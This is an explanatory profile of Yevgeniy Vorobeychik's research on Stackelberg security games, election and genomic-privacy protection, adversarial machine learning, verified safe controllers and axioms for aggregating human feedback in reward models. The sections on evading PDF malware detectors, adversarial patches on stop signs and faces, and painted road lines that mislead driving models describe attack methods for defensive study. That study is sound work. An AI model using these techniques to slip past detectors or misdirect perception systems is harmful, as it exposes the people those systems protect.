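# Yevgeniy Vorobeychik on adversarial machine learning and axioms for alignment from human feedback

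## His career and the game model behind his work

Yevgeniy Vorobeychik is a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis who studies learning systems that people have reason to manipulate. For example, a spammer might reword a message until it gets through a filter, or a housing applicant might slant the answers on a form that a program will score. He usually studies these problems with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. His more recent work on AI systems trained on the preferences of people who disagree draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of voting.

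Vorobeychik earned his first degree, in computer engineering, from Northwestern University in 2002. He received his doctorate from the University of Michigan in 2008, where Michael Wellman supervised him, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center. He then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, three years at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, and five years as an assistant professor at Vanderbilt University. He joined Washington University in St. Louis in 2018, according to that university. Nearly all his papers have co-authors. Andrew Estornell is the first author of four of the papers discussed below. Bo Li and Liang Tong worked with him on classifiers under attack, Michael Lanier on network defence, and Luise Ge and Junlin Wu on the 2024 paper about axioms for combining preferences.

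A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories (spam or not, eligible or not) by rules it has learned from labelled examples. An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained model misjudges it. A poisoning attack changes the training data so that the resulting model is wrong in a way the attacker wants. Chatbot developers show people pairs of outputs, ask which is better, and use the answers to fit a reward model, a function that scores outputs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the chatbot to score well on the reward model, so anyone who supplies false comparisons is carrying out a poisoning attack.

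### Committing first

Most of his models are versions of the Stackelberg game, in which one side, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the other, the follower, sees it and responds. The leader knows that the follower will choose whatever is best for the follower. So the leader predicts the response *b(x)* to each possible strategy *x*, then commits to the *x* that gives the leader the highest payoff given that response.

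In an invented example, an agency pays out money based on a form. A false form gains the applicant 10 if nobody checks it and costs the applicant 40 if an auditor does, while an honest form gains nothing extra either way. If the agency audits each form with probability *q*, lying gains the applicant 10(1 − *q*) − 40*q* = 10 − 50*q* on average, which is positive only when *q* is below 0.2. At exactly 0.2 the applicant is indifferent, and the usual convention resolves ties in favor of the leader, here the agency, so the applicant is honest. The agency therefore has no reason to check more than one form in five.

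The agency's ability to commit to its audits in advance matters as much as the calculation. Suppose instead that it chose them after the forms came in, and that each audit cost money. If everyone were honest, the agency would audit nobody to save money, and applicants who foresaw this would lie. Committing in advance avoids this problem.

The example also relies on chance, since nobody knows whose form the auditor will open. In Vanderbilt University's *Using game theory to predict cyberattacks on elections and voting machines*, Vorobeychik explained the point with two diamonds in separate vaults, where one diamond is far more valuable than the other. Guards could watch the more valuable diamond, but a thief who expects that will go for the cheaper one. The solution is to choose at random which vault to guard, with the odds computed from what each diamond is worth.

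### Games known only by simulation

A market with dozens of trading programs is too complex to write out by hand, unlike an audit with four payoffs, and his doctoral work belongs to a school that studied such cases by experiment. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) describes the method, which Wellman's group at Michigan developed from the early 2000s. The analyst builds a simulator and picks a limited set of strategies for each player. The simulator plays combinations of these strategies against one another many times, because the outcomes are noisy, and the average results fill a table of estimated payoffs. The analyst then looks in the table for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone, adds new strategies that would do well against it, and repeats the process.

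Wellman and colleagues list the weak points of this approach: the simulator is only a model, the payoffs are estimates, and the table covers only the strategies that somebody thought to include, so an equilibrium of the table may not be an equilibrium of the actual game.

Vorobeychik's early contribution was to apply the method to the rules themselves. Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2006), in *Empirical mechanism design*, studied a research tournament in which trading programs ran a simulated supply chain. The organisers disliked the programs' early buying of parts and had changed several rules to discourage it, without success. The three researchers estimated how the outcome depended on a key rule and concluded that probably no reasonable setting would have worked. *Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to Mechanism Design* (2025) reports that they analysed five levels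 of storage cost and that none deterred the early buying without sacrificing profitability. This is already effectively a Stackelberg problem, since the organiser commits to a rule, the traders settle into an equilibrium under it, and the organiser wants the rule whose equilibrium it prefers.

Twenty years later, Vorobeychik applies the same approach to computer security. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026) models a game between an attacker who takes over devices and a defender who protects them, each with only a partial view of the network. The game runs in a simulator, *CyGym* (2025), and Lanier and Vorobeychik search for an equilibrium with a procedure called double oracle. Each side starts with a few strategies. The program solves that small game, computes each side's best response to the other's current mix of strategies,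 adds both responses to the game and solves it again. If the best responses are exact, the procedure ends at an equilibrium of the full game. Nobody can compute exact best responses on a large network, so they approximate them with reinforcement learning.

The approximations also take a lot of computation, because the learner has to consider actions on every device. Lanier and Vorobeychik train a small network to score the devices and let the learner act only on the highest-scoring few. At their settings, that means three devices out of 1,000 or four out of 10,000. They also store earlier evaluations of actions for reuse. If the best discarded action is never more than Δ better than the best one kept, the loss in long-run value is at most Δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the future. They set γ to 0.99, so the bound is 100Δ, which is reassuring only if the scoring is very good. The bound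 also leaves out errors from the stored evaluations.

At 1,000 devices the method reached an average utility per device of 0.140, against 0.070 for the version without device selection. This is thin evidence, because the error bars come from only two random seeds, and at 10 devices they are too wide to distinguish the leading methods. The measure is also odd. The game is defined as zero-sum, meaning one side gains what the other loses, so the two sides' utilities should average to zero. The reported averages are positive, so the simulated payoffs cannot be strictly opposed, and a higher average does not necessarily mean a better defence.

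The amount of computation remains a problem for the whole approach. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, a 2026 paper, reports that solving a payoff table takes milliseconds, but computing each entry takes many runs of the full simulator, and the table has one entry for every pair of defender and attacker strategies.

### Elections

Vorobeychik had used double oracle a decade earlier, on a problem with a more definite answer. In *Optimally Protecting Elections*, a 2016 conference paper, Yin, Vorobeychik and colleagues considered an attacker who shuts down polling places to stop the rightful winner from winning. The defender commits to a random allocation of *m* protective resources among the polling places. The attacker responds by striking *k* polling places, but attacks on protected ones have no effect. The defender tries to minimise the probability that the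 result changes, while the attacker tries to maximise it. Since this game is zero-sum, the defender's best commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, and double oracle can find it.

Without protection, the best attack is easy to find. Suppose the winner leads a rival by 3 votes at one polling place and by 2 at another, and trails by 1 at a third. An attacker who can close two places closes the first two, and the rival wins by one vote. In general, the attacker can consider each rival in turn and remove the places where the winner's margin over that rival is greatest. When the protection is random, finding the best attack is NP-hard (no known method is fast on every instance), even with two candidates. Yin and colleagues rightly do not treat this as a defence, because people routinely solve large instances of NP-hard problems, and the team's own program solves this one with integer programming.

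They tested it on a dataset from the 2002 French presidential election, with 2,597 votes for 16 candidates in six districts. In the most favourable case, the attacker's chance of success fell from 1 under simpler defences to nearly 0. Six districts is a small test, but the assumption about the attacker is harsh. Asked whether real attackers would have such an algorithm, Vorobeychik told Vanderbilt University, "Our work assumes the worst case scenario — that they do."

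### People who answer forms

Unlike an election saboteur, whose goal is the opposite of the defender's, a family applying for housing only wants the housing. Researchers call this milder problem strategic classification, and the audit example above simplifies a model from *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020). In the model, the agency commits to a scoring rule and an audit policy, and applicants then submit true or false reports. An applicant caught lying loses the benefit and pays a fine. With a limited number of audits, the agency tries to minimize the largest gain that any applicant could expect from lying.

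With no audits, the only way to keep people honest is to ignore everything they report about themselves. With audits, and a benefit for everyone who scores above a fixed line, the best policy is simply to audit all suspicious reports with equal probability. A report is suspicious if the person's true answers might have earned a worse chance of the benefit. Equal auditing works because all lies that clear the line are worth the same, so if the agency audited some of them less often, people would tell those instead. But working out which reports are suspicious can be NP-hard, and when benefits are scarce and go only to the top *k* scorers, equal auditing is only approximately optimal.

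In the audit model, the agency foresees the lying. *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (Estornell, Das and colleagues, 2021) studies a designer who does not, and who wants a classifier that treats two groups alike. The designer commits to a cut-off score, chosen on honest data to balance accuracy against the gap between the groups. Applicants then inflate their scores as far as a budget allows. For some range of budgets, and under mild conditions on the data, the fair classifier ends up less fair than an ordinary one exactly when its cut-off is higher.

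The reversal happens because inflating everyone's score has the same effect as lowering the cut-off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gap between the groups is widest at a cut-off of 0.4 and shrinks on either side. The accurate classifier uses 0.5 and the fair one 0.6. If everybody adds 0.2 to their score, the cut-offs behave like 0.3 and 0.4, and the fair classifier now has the widest gap. It had achieved fairness by rejecting members of the advantaged group who scored just above the accurate classifier's cut-off, and they are the people best placed to raise their scores enough to be accepted. The exact result holds for a single score. Estornell and colleagues prove less for many features, but they found the reversal common in experiments on several datasets.

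### Half-truths and genomes

*Deception through Half-Truths* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2019) models a victim who is even less prepared. An attacker sees a list of facts and hides up to *k* of them to push an observer's prediction of the future as far from the truth as possible. The observer applies correct probabilistic reasoning to the remaining facts but doesn't know that any have been hidden. The attacker moves first, as the leader does in a Stackelberg game, but the observer doesn't respond strategically.

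The attacker never lies, but can make the observer's prediction arbitrarily wrong by hiding facts. The proof uses a long list of possible facts, each rarely present, any one of which would completely change the future. If the list is long enough, a few probably are present. The attacker hides exactly those, and the observer assumes that each missing item is almost certainly absent, as it usually is. An observer who suspected an attack would draw the opposite conclusion from the same gaps. Choosing the best items to hide is in general NP-hard even to approximate, which offers some protection, but the attacker can do it efficiently when the future depends linearly on the facts.

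Hiding information can also protect people, as in Vorobeychik's work with Bradley Malin, a specialist in health-data privacy at Vanderbilt. In *A Game Theoretic Framework for Analyzing Re-Identification Risk*, by Wan, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2015), a publisher commits to a level of detail for each medical record, such as an exact age or only a range. The recipient then decides whether to try to identify the person. The publisher maximises the value of the shared data minus the expected loss from identification, while the recipient seeks a profit. In the case study, a record was worth $1,200, a successful identification was worth $300 and an attempt cost $4, so an attempt was profitable only if its chance of success exceeded 4/300, or about 1.3 percent.

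The optimal policy earned the publisher $1,195.50 per record on average, but left about a fifth of the records worth attacking. Requiring that no record be worth attacking lowered the average only to $1,169.80. Safe Harbor, a standard method in US health-privacy rules for removing identifying details, earned much less, roughly $850 to $870. The $300 figure is uncertain, however, because the researchers knew of no fine for re-identification and substituted fines for data breaches.

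*Using game theory to thwart multistage privacy intrusions when sharing data* (Wan, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2021) models a game in which the person sharing their genome moves first, choosing which genetic markers and personal details to mask. The adversary sees the rest and decides whether to attack. An attack uses genealogy records to guess the person's surname, then searches public records for a match. In a simulated population, the attacker identified about 76 percent of subjects when they had no protection. Optimal masking cut this to under 1 percent, with about 86 percent of the data still shared. When subjects could only share everything or nothing, they shared about 30 percent of the data and the attacker identified about 6 percent of subjects.

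These figures apply to an adversary who weighs the costs of an attack. A $4 loss would not deter someone who attacks out of spite or to make a point. *A decade of research on genetic privacy*, a review of work at Vanderbilt, describes the game-theoretic approach as tailored to recipients with reasonable resources, not to adversaries with unlimited means.

### Two kinds of safety

All these games assume that the first mover knows what counts as harm, such as a stolen election, a false form, or a name attached to a genome. In a talk at the University of Chicago, *Achieving AI Safety in a Contested World* (2025), Vorobeychik said that this assumption often fails for AI systems, and that the meaning of safety has become broad and in some cases contested. He proposed dividing the subject into objective and subjective safety. Objective safety covers matters on which there is no reasonable dispute,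 and his example is a self-driving car that runs over a pedestrian. Subjective safety covers matters on which people can legitimately differ, such as how aggressively the car should merge onto a freeway. Some passengers find an aggressive merge efficient while others find it dangerous, and a chatbot's answer may seem neutral to some readers and offensive to others.

Objective and subjective safety require different mathematics. For objective safety, he presented methods that train a controller and prove that it stays within safe limits, and planning methods that combine language models with formal logic. For subjective safety, he presented an axiomatic framework for learning from people whose preferences conflict, and a reinforcement learning method for handling many specifications of a task.

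## Defending classifiers and controllers against attack

Vorobeychik's work on defence concerns objective safety goals, since nobody disputes that a detector should catch malicious files or that a drone should avoid hitting a wall. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the 2018 textbook he wrote with Murat Kantarcioglu, classifies attacks by when they happen. The two types, according to the publisher's description on Schweitzer Online, are decision-time attacks, which include evasion, and poisoning attacks. The book covers attack and defence separately for each type, then turns to deep learning.

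### Training against the attacker's response

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, treat defence as choosing the model *h* that achieves

max *u*(*h*; *O*(*h*; *D*)).

Here *D* is the data, *O*(*h*; *D*) is the set of altered inputs that the attacker produces against *h*, and *u* is what the defender cares about, such as accuracy after the attack. Ordinary machine learning treats the data as fixed, but here changing the model *h* changes the inputs it will face, because *O* depends on *h*. This makes the problem a Stackelberg game with the defender as leader. *O* can be a mathematical model of an attacker or a real attack program.

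Li and Vorobeychik studied an early form of this game in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014). Their spammer has an ideal message and a limited number of tries to find the closest variant that passes the filter. Earlier models counted every changed word as a move away from the ideal. But replacing "money" with "cash" barely affects the spammer's message, so Li and Vorobeychik counted such swaps as small changes. This revealed a problem with the common practice of dropping words that add little accuracy, which is meant to keep the filter from learning accidents of its training data. A filter that checks fewer words also misses more synonyms. In tests on the Enron email collection, the best number of words was higher when an attacker was present.

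They solved the game as one large optimisation problem, with the attackers' responses written in as constraints. Two years later, Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, reported that this method could handle only 10 to 30 features. They proposed a form of adversarial retraining instead:

1. Train a model on the original data.
2. For each malicious example, compute the altered version that the attacker would use against this model.
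3. Add the altered versions to the training data, labelled as malicious, and keep the originals.
4. Train again, and repeat until the attacker produces nothing new.

This procedure works with any learning algorithm, and in their experiments it stopped after 5 to 20 rounds. When it stops, every attack on the final model is already in the training data. The training loss (the total penalty for errors) therefore includes the loss from those attacks, so it is guaranteed to be at least as high as the model's loss under attack.

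The guarantee covers only the training data, and it fails if real attackers find better evasions than *O* does. This gap is serious because finding the best evasion is NP-hard in many models. Li and colleagues search from many random starting points and prove a weaker, probabilistic bound. The guarantee also fails if the designer removes or reweights the added examples to restore the original balance of the data. On a version of the Enron data with 30 features, retraining did nearly as well as the 2014 method and ran much faster. Li and Vorobeychik later returned to exact solutions in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, which covers features that are either present or absent.

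### Malware in PDF files

These studies used feature-space attacks, which can include changes that nobody could make to a real file. For instance, adding an object to a PDF makes the file larger, but an attacker who edits only the numbers that represent the file can add the object and shrink the file. The distance between the old and new numbers is usually used to measure how much a change hinders the attacker, but it is also a poor guide to this. Padding a file with inert code changes the numbers a lot but doesn't harm the malware, while removing a single tag may break it.

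In a 2019 security conference paper, Tong and colleagues tested whether defences built on feature-space attacks also work against a realizable one. They trained detectors on 5,586 malicious and 4,476 harmless PDFs from the Contagio archive, and measured ordinary accuracy on another 5,276 malicious and 4,459 harmless files. Two of the four detectors, SL2013 and its successor Hidost, examine how a file is organised. SL2013 checks for 6,087 paths through the file's internal structure, and Hidost merges similar paths into 961 features. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses 135 features of a file's content and metadata, such as its size. One version uses the numerical values, and the other records only whether each value is zero.

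The realizable attack was EvadeML, an existing program that alters PDFs by trial and error and checks that they are still malicious. The researchers ran it on 100 malicious files held out from training. The table gives the percentage of these files on which evasion failed.

| Detector | Undefended | Feature-space retraining | Feature-space retraining with conserved features | Retraining on EvadeML |
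|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate, numerical | 2 | 100 | not applicable | 96 |
| PDFRate, zero or not | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 (no retraining needed) |

Each percentage point is one file, so the difference between 98 and 100 means little. But for the two structural detectors, ordinary feature-space retraining left a large gap, and using conserved features closed most or all of it.

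A conserved feature is one the attacker cannot change in isolation without breaking the malware, such as the path to a script that runs when the file opens. An automated procedure found eight in SL2013, seven in Hidost and four in the simpler PDFRate. Tong and colleagues then repeated the feature-space retraining but did not let the simulated attacker change those features. Without that restriction, the training data would presumably include many examples that could not work as malware, and the model would adapt to attacks it will never face.

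Standard statistical methods don't find these features. When the researchers limited a linear model to eight features, only three of the eight were conserved. Features that correlate strongly with malware, such as a missing author name, often reflect the attacker's laziness and are easy to change. Choosing the features by hand was also unreliable. When the researchers protected only the features that involve JavaScript, SL2013 reached 100 percent but Hidost reached only 53 percent.

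A detector that uses only conserved features is an impractical alternative. The SL2013 version stopped every EvadeML attack, but it missed 11 percent of ordinary malware at a setting where it flagged 4 percent of harmless files. Retraining with conserved features kept the information in the other features and reduced accuracy only slightly, mostly at very low false-alarm rates.

Retraining SL2013 on the real attack, EvadeML, seems to give the best defence against EvadeML itself, but it held up badly against other attacks. Against MalGAN, which uses a neural network to add harmless-looking features, the detectors retrained on EvadeML mostly scored 0 percent, while those retrained with conserved features scored 100 percent in every case. The likely reason is that retraining with conserved features covers many more kinds of evasion. EvadeML's search produces only certain kinds of files, and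 a model retrained on them learns to catch those kinds. The feature-space attacker can change anything except the conserved features to make a file look harmless.

The conserved-feature models were still vulnerable to some attacks. An attack called Reverse Mimicry hides malicious code inside harmless files, sometimes at paths that SL2013 and Hidost do not check. The retrained Hidost did nearly 20 points better against it than a detector using conserved features alone, but Tong and colleagues suspect that structural detectors are inherently difficult to harden. They also built an attack that exploits a bug in how PDFRate reads files. It defeated the version using only conserved features every time, but the retrained version stopped 98 percent of attempts. This result surprised the researchers, who don't fully explain why the defence works when the attacker can get around the conserved features.

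They also note that they tested only one kind of defence, one measure of the attacker's cost and one type of file. They add that their definition of conserved features covers only features that are either present or absent, and that the JavaScript results leave it unclear how much a small mistake in the list would matter.

Vorobeychik has also studied attacks on models that learn from graphs, such as a program that predicts hidden ties in a social network from the contacts people have in common. An attacker can mislead such a program by deleting links, without changing any information about the people.

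### Stickers and painted lines

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, asked the same question about images. The usual defences assume that an attacker changes every pixel slightly, but someone who puts stickers on a stop sign, or wears specially printed glasses to fool face recognition, changes a small area as much as they like.

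The researchers first tested two standard defences. Adversarial training, the same idea as adversarial retraining, trained the model on images with small changes across the whole image. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the model's most common answer. Against strong versions of the glasses attack, the best adversarially trained model was right less than 40 percent of the time, and smoothing did worse. Both defences worked much better against the attacks they were designed for, which suggests that they did poorly here because the glasses attack is a different kind of attack.

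Wu and colleagues replaced it with a simple model of what physical attacks have in common. The attacker may place one rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the image and fill it with any pattern. To keep training fast, their program first finds the most damaging position using a plain grey rectangle, then computes the pattern. The classifier trains on the resulting images. The rectangle covered about 5 percent of a traffic-sign image and 10 percent of a face image.

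Under the strongest sticker attack on 40 stop signs, an undefended classifier was right 25 percent of the time. Adversarial training raised this to 42.5 percent, smoothing to 62.5 percent and the rectangle defence to 90.5 percent. The rectangle defence also recognised every unaltered stop sign, but its accuracy across all 16 types of sign fell from 98.7 to 92.5 percent. A faster way of choosing the rectangle's position gave 84 percent accuracy under attack and 95.8 percent on ordinary signs.

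The defence breaks down once an adversarial patch covers enough of a face. With a patch over 20 percent of the face, one version was still right 81 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent with no defence. At 25 percent coverage, that version's accuracy fell to 24 percent, and the accuracy of a version trained on square patches fell to 44 percent.

All of these attacks were digital simulations. Wu and colleagues argue that this makes the test harder than a real attack, because a real sticker must also survive printing and changes in viewpoint. Their argument is reasonable for the attacks they tested, but there is no proof that the defence would withstand a better-designed one. Other researchers have since used the rectangle as a test. In *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning* (2022), the rectangle cut an ordinary classifier's accuracy on a standard image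 collection from 93 to 33 percent. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) examines what classifiers learn from adversarial training, and distinguishes features that belong to one category from those that two categories share.

In *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019), Boloor, He and colleagues, including Vorobeychik, studied driving models that turn camera images directly into steering commands. In a simulator, black lines painted on the road misled the models, which were highly vulnerable on right turns and less so when driving straight. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019), a longer study, reports lane violations and crashes. It suggests that the model partly mistakes the lines for a curb or barrier of the kind common in left turns, and so steers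 sharply left when it should turn right.

### Controllers that keep working under attack

A controller chooses actions repeatedly, so an attacker can interfere at every step, and small mistakes can add up. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022), Junlin Wu and Vorobeychik trained programs to play Atari games while an attacker altered each screen. The attacker could change every pixel by up to ε, on a scale where 1 is the full range of brightness. In Pong, the best earlier method tolerated changes of only up to ε = 5/255.

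Wu and Vorobeychik start with a small ε and raise it in stages, training several times at each stage and starting the next from the best result. Raising ε gradually worked poorly on its own, because a bad result at one stage spoils all the later ones. Their program can also skip levels that the current player already withstands.

In Pong, the new method scored a perfect 21 at ε = 25/255, while the simple gradual method lost every point. In BankHeist, one version averaged about 960 points at 15/255, while no comparison method exceeded 9. The gain was smaller in Freeway, where the best new score at the highest level tested was 21.2 and the best earlier one was 20.0.

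These scores show how the players did against particular attacks. Some training methods leave a model with misleading gradients, the signals that many attacks follow, so those attacks fail even though the model is still fragile. Wu and Vorobeychik found this problem in some of their own models, so they ran four attacks and reported the lowest score, though another attack might lower it further.

### Proving that a controller is safe

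A proof can cover every starting point in a region, including those that no test tried. For a controller meant to bring a system to a target state and keep it there, the standard tool is a Lyapunov function. It assigns a number *V*(*x*) to each state *x*, which must be zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. For example, if *x* is a car's distance from the centre of its lane and the controller halves *x* at each step, then *V*(*x*) = *x*² works, because each step cuts *V* to a quarter of its previous value.

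Most real systems have no such obvious function. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020) trains a neural network to supply both the controller and *V*. A solver looks for states that break the conditions, and any it finds are added to the training data. This closely resembles adversarial retraining, with the solver as the attacker.

In *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023), Junlin Wu, Kantaros and colleagues extended the approach to systems that act in separate steps, as computer-run controllers do. The next state is *f*(*x*, *u*), where *u* is the controller's action and *f* is the model of how the system moves, so checking that *V* falls requires knowing *f*. The verifier divides the states into small boxes and encloses *f* between simple upper and lower bounds in each. If no point within those bounds breaks the conditions, no real state in the box does either. If the verifier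 finds a false alarm, it splits the box and tries again. The proof applies to a real machine only as far as *f* describes that machine.

Very close to the target, *V* is nearly zero and its decrease is hard to check. The researchers therefore exclude a small area around the target from this check and prove that the system reaches that area. Outside it, *V* falls by at least a fixed amount ζ at each step. If the system never entered the area, *V* would drop below zero after about *V*(*x*₀)/ζ steps, where *x*₀ is the starting state, but the conditions rule that out.

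The guarantee holds only for starting states in a region of attraction, which the proof shows the system cannot leave. For an inverted pendulum, the new method's region had an average area of 61, compared with 14 for the best other method. The new method was also the only one to produce a proof for a pole balanced on a cart and for a drone taking off and landing. The drone case took 13 hours on average. The proven regions for these two systems measured 0.021 and 0.011. If those are volumes, they are only about 0.1 and 0.02 percent of the boxes that the program checked.

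*Neural Event-Triggered Control with Optimal Scheduling* (2025) extends research on learned Lyapunov functions to event-triggered control, in which a controller updates its action only when a certain condition is met.

A controller that reaches its target may still hit obstacles on the way. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) prove that a controller is safe for a fixed number of steps, *K*. For each step, their verifier computes a box that contains every state the system could be in, from any start in a given region. If none of the boxes touches an unsafe state, the controller is safe for *K* steps. The boxes are larger than necessary and get looser with each step, so a controller that fails the check may still be safe.

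The training method raises *K* gradually and keeps returning to starting regions that came close to danger. If one controller cannot cover all the starting regions, the method trains others for the rest. It again requires known dynamics, this time as a neural network that approximates the system.

The proofs covered 80 steps for lane following, compared with 8 for the best competing method. They covered 50 steps for avoiding moving vehicles (compared with 13), 50 for a drone in two dimensions (14) and 15 for a drone in three (4). This comparison favours the new method, because the others train for safety but not for easy verification. In lane following, all the competing methods were safe in over 99.9 percent of tests, and the best of them had an average reward of 383, compared with 214 for the new controller. On the other tasks, the new controller lost little or no reward.

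The new controllers were proved safe only for the first 15 to 80 steps of a 500-step run, though they had no violations over full runs in tests from 10 million sampled starting states. Some other methods try to prove that a system starting in a safe set stays there after each step, and so stays there forever. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee is stronger, but say it has been extremely hard to achieve for all but the simplest systems.

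Their proof also assumes that the controller receives the true state of the system, so it would not cover an attacker who alters the screen in Pong or paints lines on a road.

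## Combining the preferences of people who disagree

When developers ask people which of two chatbot answers is better, some will disagree even though nobody is careless or lying. Such disagreements belong to what Vorobeychik calls subjective safety. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern et al., 2024) examines how a reward model should combine conflicting preferences. Its authors are Luise Ge, Junlin Wu and Vorobeychik at Washington University, and Daniel Halpern, Evi Micha, Ariel Procaccia and Itai Shapira, then at Harvard.

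The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response *a* a score *r(a)* and assumes that a person prefers *a* to *b* with probability

P(*a* over *b*) = e^*r(a)* / (e^*r(a)* + e^*r(b)*).

Equal scores mean an even split, and a gap of ln 2, about 0.69, means that two thirds of answers favour *a*. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed answers most likely. This is the same as minimising the loss

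Σ *n*(*a* over *b*) · ln(1 + e^(*r(b)* − *r(a)*)),

where *n*(*a* over *b*) is the number of people who prefer *a* to *b* and the sum covers every ordered pair.

The formula treats people's judgments as noisy measurements of one true score. If two thirds of people want blunt answers and one third want gentle ones, the model represents them as a single public that slightly prefers bluntness and often makes mistakes. Ge and colleagues argue that this is wrong when the differences come from people's values. Fitting a reward model is then a kind of vote, and social choice theory judges voting rules by axioms, which are requirements that a good rule should always meet.

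### Voting with linear rewards

In an ordinary election, every candidate is on the ballot. A reward model also has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it works from their features. Ge and colleagues assume that each candidate *c* (a prompt with a response) has a list of numbers *x_c*, and that its reward is

*r(c)* = θ · *x_c*,

the sum of the features weighted by the numbers in θ. This matches a reward model built on a frozen language model, where *x_c* is the model's internal representation and training changes only θ. Each voter also has a private θ and ranks the candidates by it. The researchers call this setting linear social choice.

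Linear rewards can produce few of the possible rankings. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives a simple case in which three candidates have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can only rank them in that order or its reverse, so four of the six possible rankings are unattainable. With two features and ten candidates, at most 90 of the 3,628,800 rankings are attainable. Each of the 45 pairs of candidates is tied along one line through the origin in the plane of reward weights. These lines cut the plane into at most 90 sectors, each with one ranking.

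Ge and colleagues focus on two axioms:

- **Pareto optimality:** if every voter prefers *a* to *b*, the collective ranking puts *a* above *b*.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if one attainable ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule must output it.

Pairwise majority consistency requires nothing when majority preferences form a cycle, where majorities prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*. Dong, Yu and Pourpart point out in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) that no scores can match such a cycle, because the score differences around it must add up to zero.

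### How fitting can reverse a unanimous preference

The paper's main negative result, Theorem 3.1, is that minimising a loss can violate both axioms. It covers any loss function ℓ that falls below ℓ(0) somewhere and is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex. The Bradley-Terry loss and most common alternatives meet these conditions.

The example below adapts the one in the proof, but its numbers are newly calculated. Two thirds of voters have the vector (1, 1) and one third have (−1, 0). The candidates are *a*, *b*, *c* and a near-copy of each. The symbol ε stands for a small positive number.

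| Candidate | Features | Reward for the two thirds | Reward for the one third | Fitted reward, θ ≈ (0.47, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| *a′* | (2 − ε, 1) | 3 − ε | −2 + ε | 0.94 − 0.47ε |
| *b* | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
| *b′* | (1 − ε, 1) | 2 − ε | −1 + ε | 0.47 − 0.47ε |
| *c′* | (−ε, 2ε) | ε | ε | −0.47ε |
| *c* | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every voter prefers *c′* to *c*, but the fitted reward puts *c* above *c′*. This violates Pareto optimality. It also violates pairwise majority consistency, because the vector (1, 1) produces a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, but the fitted reward produces a different one.

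It is easier to see where the fitted θ comes from without the copies. Two thirds of voters prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *a* to *c*, and the rest prefer the reverse. A gap of 0.69 would fit each comparison best on its own. But the gap between *a* and *c* is the sum of the other two, so the three gaps cannot all be 0.69. The best overall fit is 0.47 for each of the two smaller gaps and 0.94 for the large one. The gap between *a* and *b* is θ₁, the first number in θ, and the gap between *b* and *c* is θ₁ + θ₂, so these two gaps are equal only if θ₂ is zero.

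So the disputed comparisons determine the direction of θ, and the fitted reward ignores the second feature. *c′* is higher than *c* on the second feature but slightly lower on the first, so it gets a lower reward. The unanimous comparison between *c* and *c′* has little influence because the two are so close that its penalty is about ln 2 whichever way they are ranked.

At ε = 0.01, the fitted θ moves only to about (0.46, 0.02), and *c* still scores about 0.004 higher than *c′*. At ε = 0.1, *c* and *c′* are far enough apart for the fit to rank them correctly.

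In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) compare this effect to a limited budget. If all voters agreed, making θ longer would keep lowering the loss. When they disagree, large gaps raise the loss on disputed pairs, which limits the length of θ. Its direction then depends most on common comparisons and on comparisons between very different responses. Hollender and Kraiczy show that if the length of θ is fixed, the reversal can happen even with a single voter.

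The published proof contains a slip. It places *c′* at (−ε, δε) with δ below 1 and gives the majority the vector (1, 1). Those voters' reward for *c′* is then (δ − 1)ε, which is negative, so they would prefer *c*. Nasipuri and colleagues report the error in a footnote and say that it can be corrected. For example, the vector (1, *k*) gives the intended ranking for any *k* above 1/δ, so the theorem still holds. The example above avoids the problem by using δ = 2.

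### Counting only majorities

One possible remedy is to penalise θ only for disagreeing with the majority on a pair, regardless of the majority's size. Ge and colleagues prove that this restores pairwise majority consistency for essentially any non-decreasing loss. If an attainable ranking matches every majority, scaling up the θ that produces it pushes the total loss towards its minimum. Any other ranking disagrees with the majority on at least one pair and incurs a fixed penalty.

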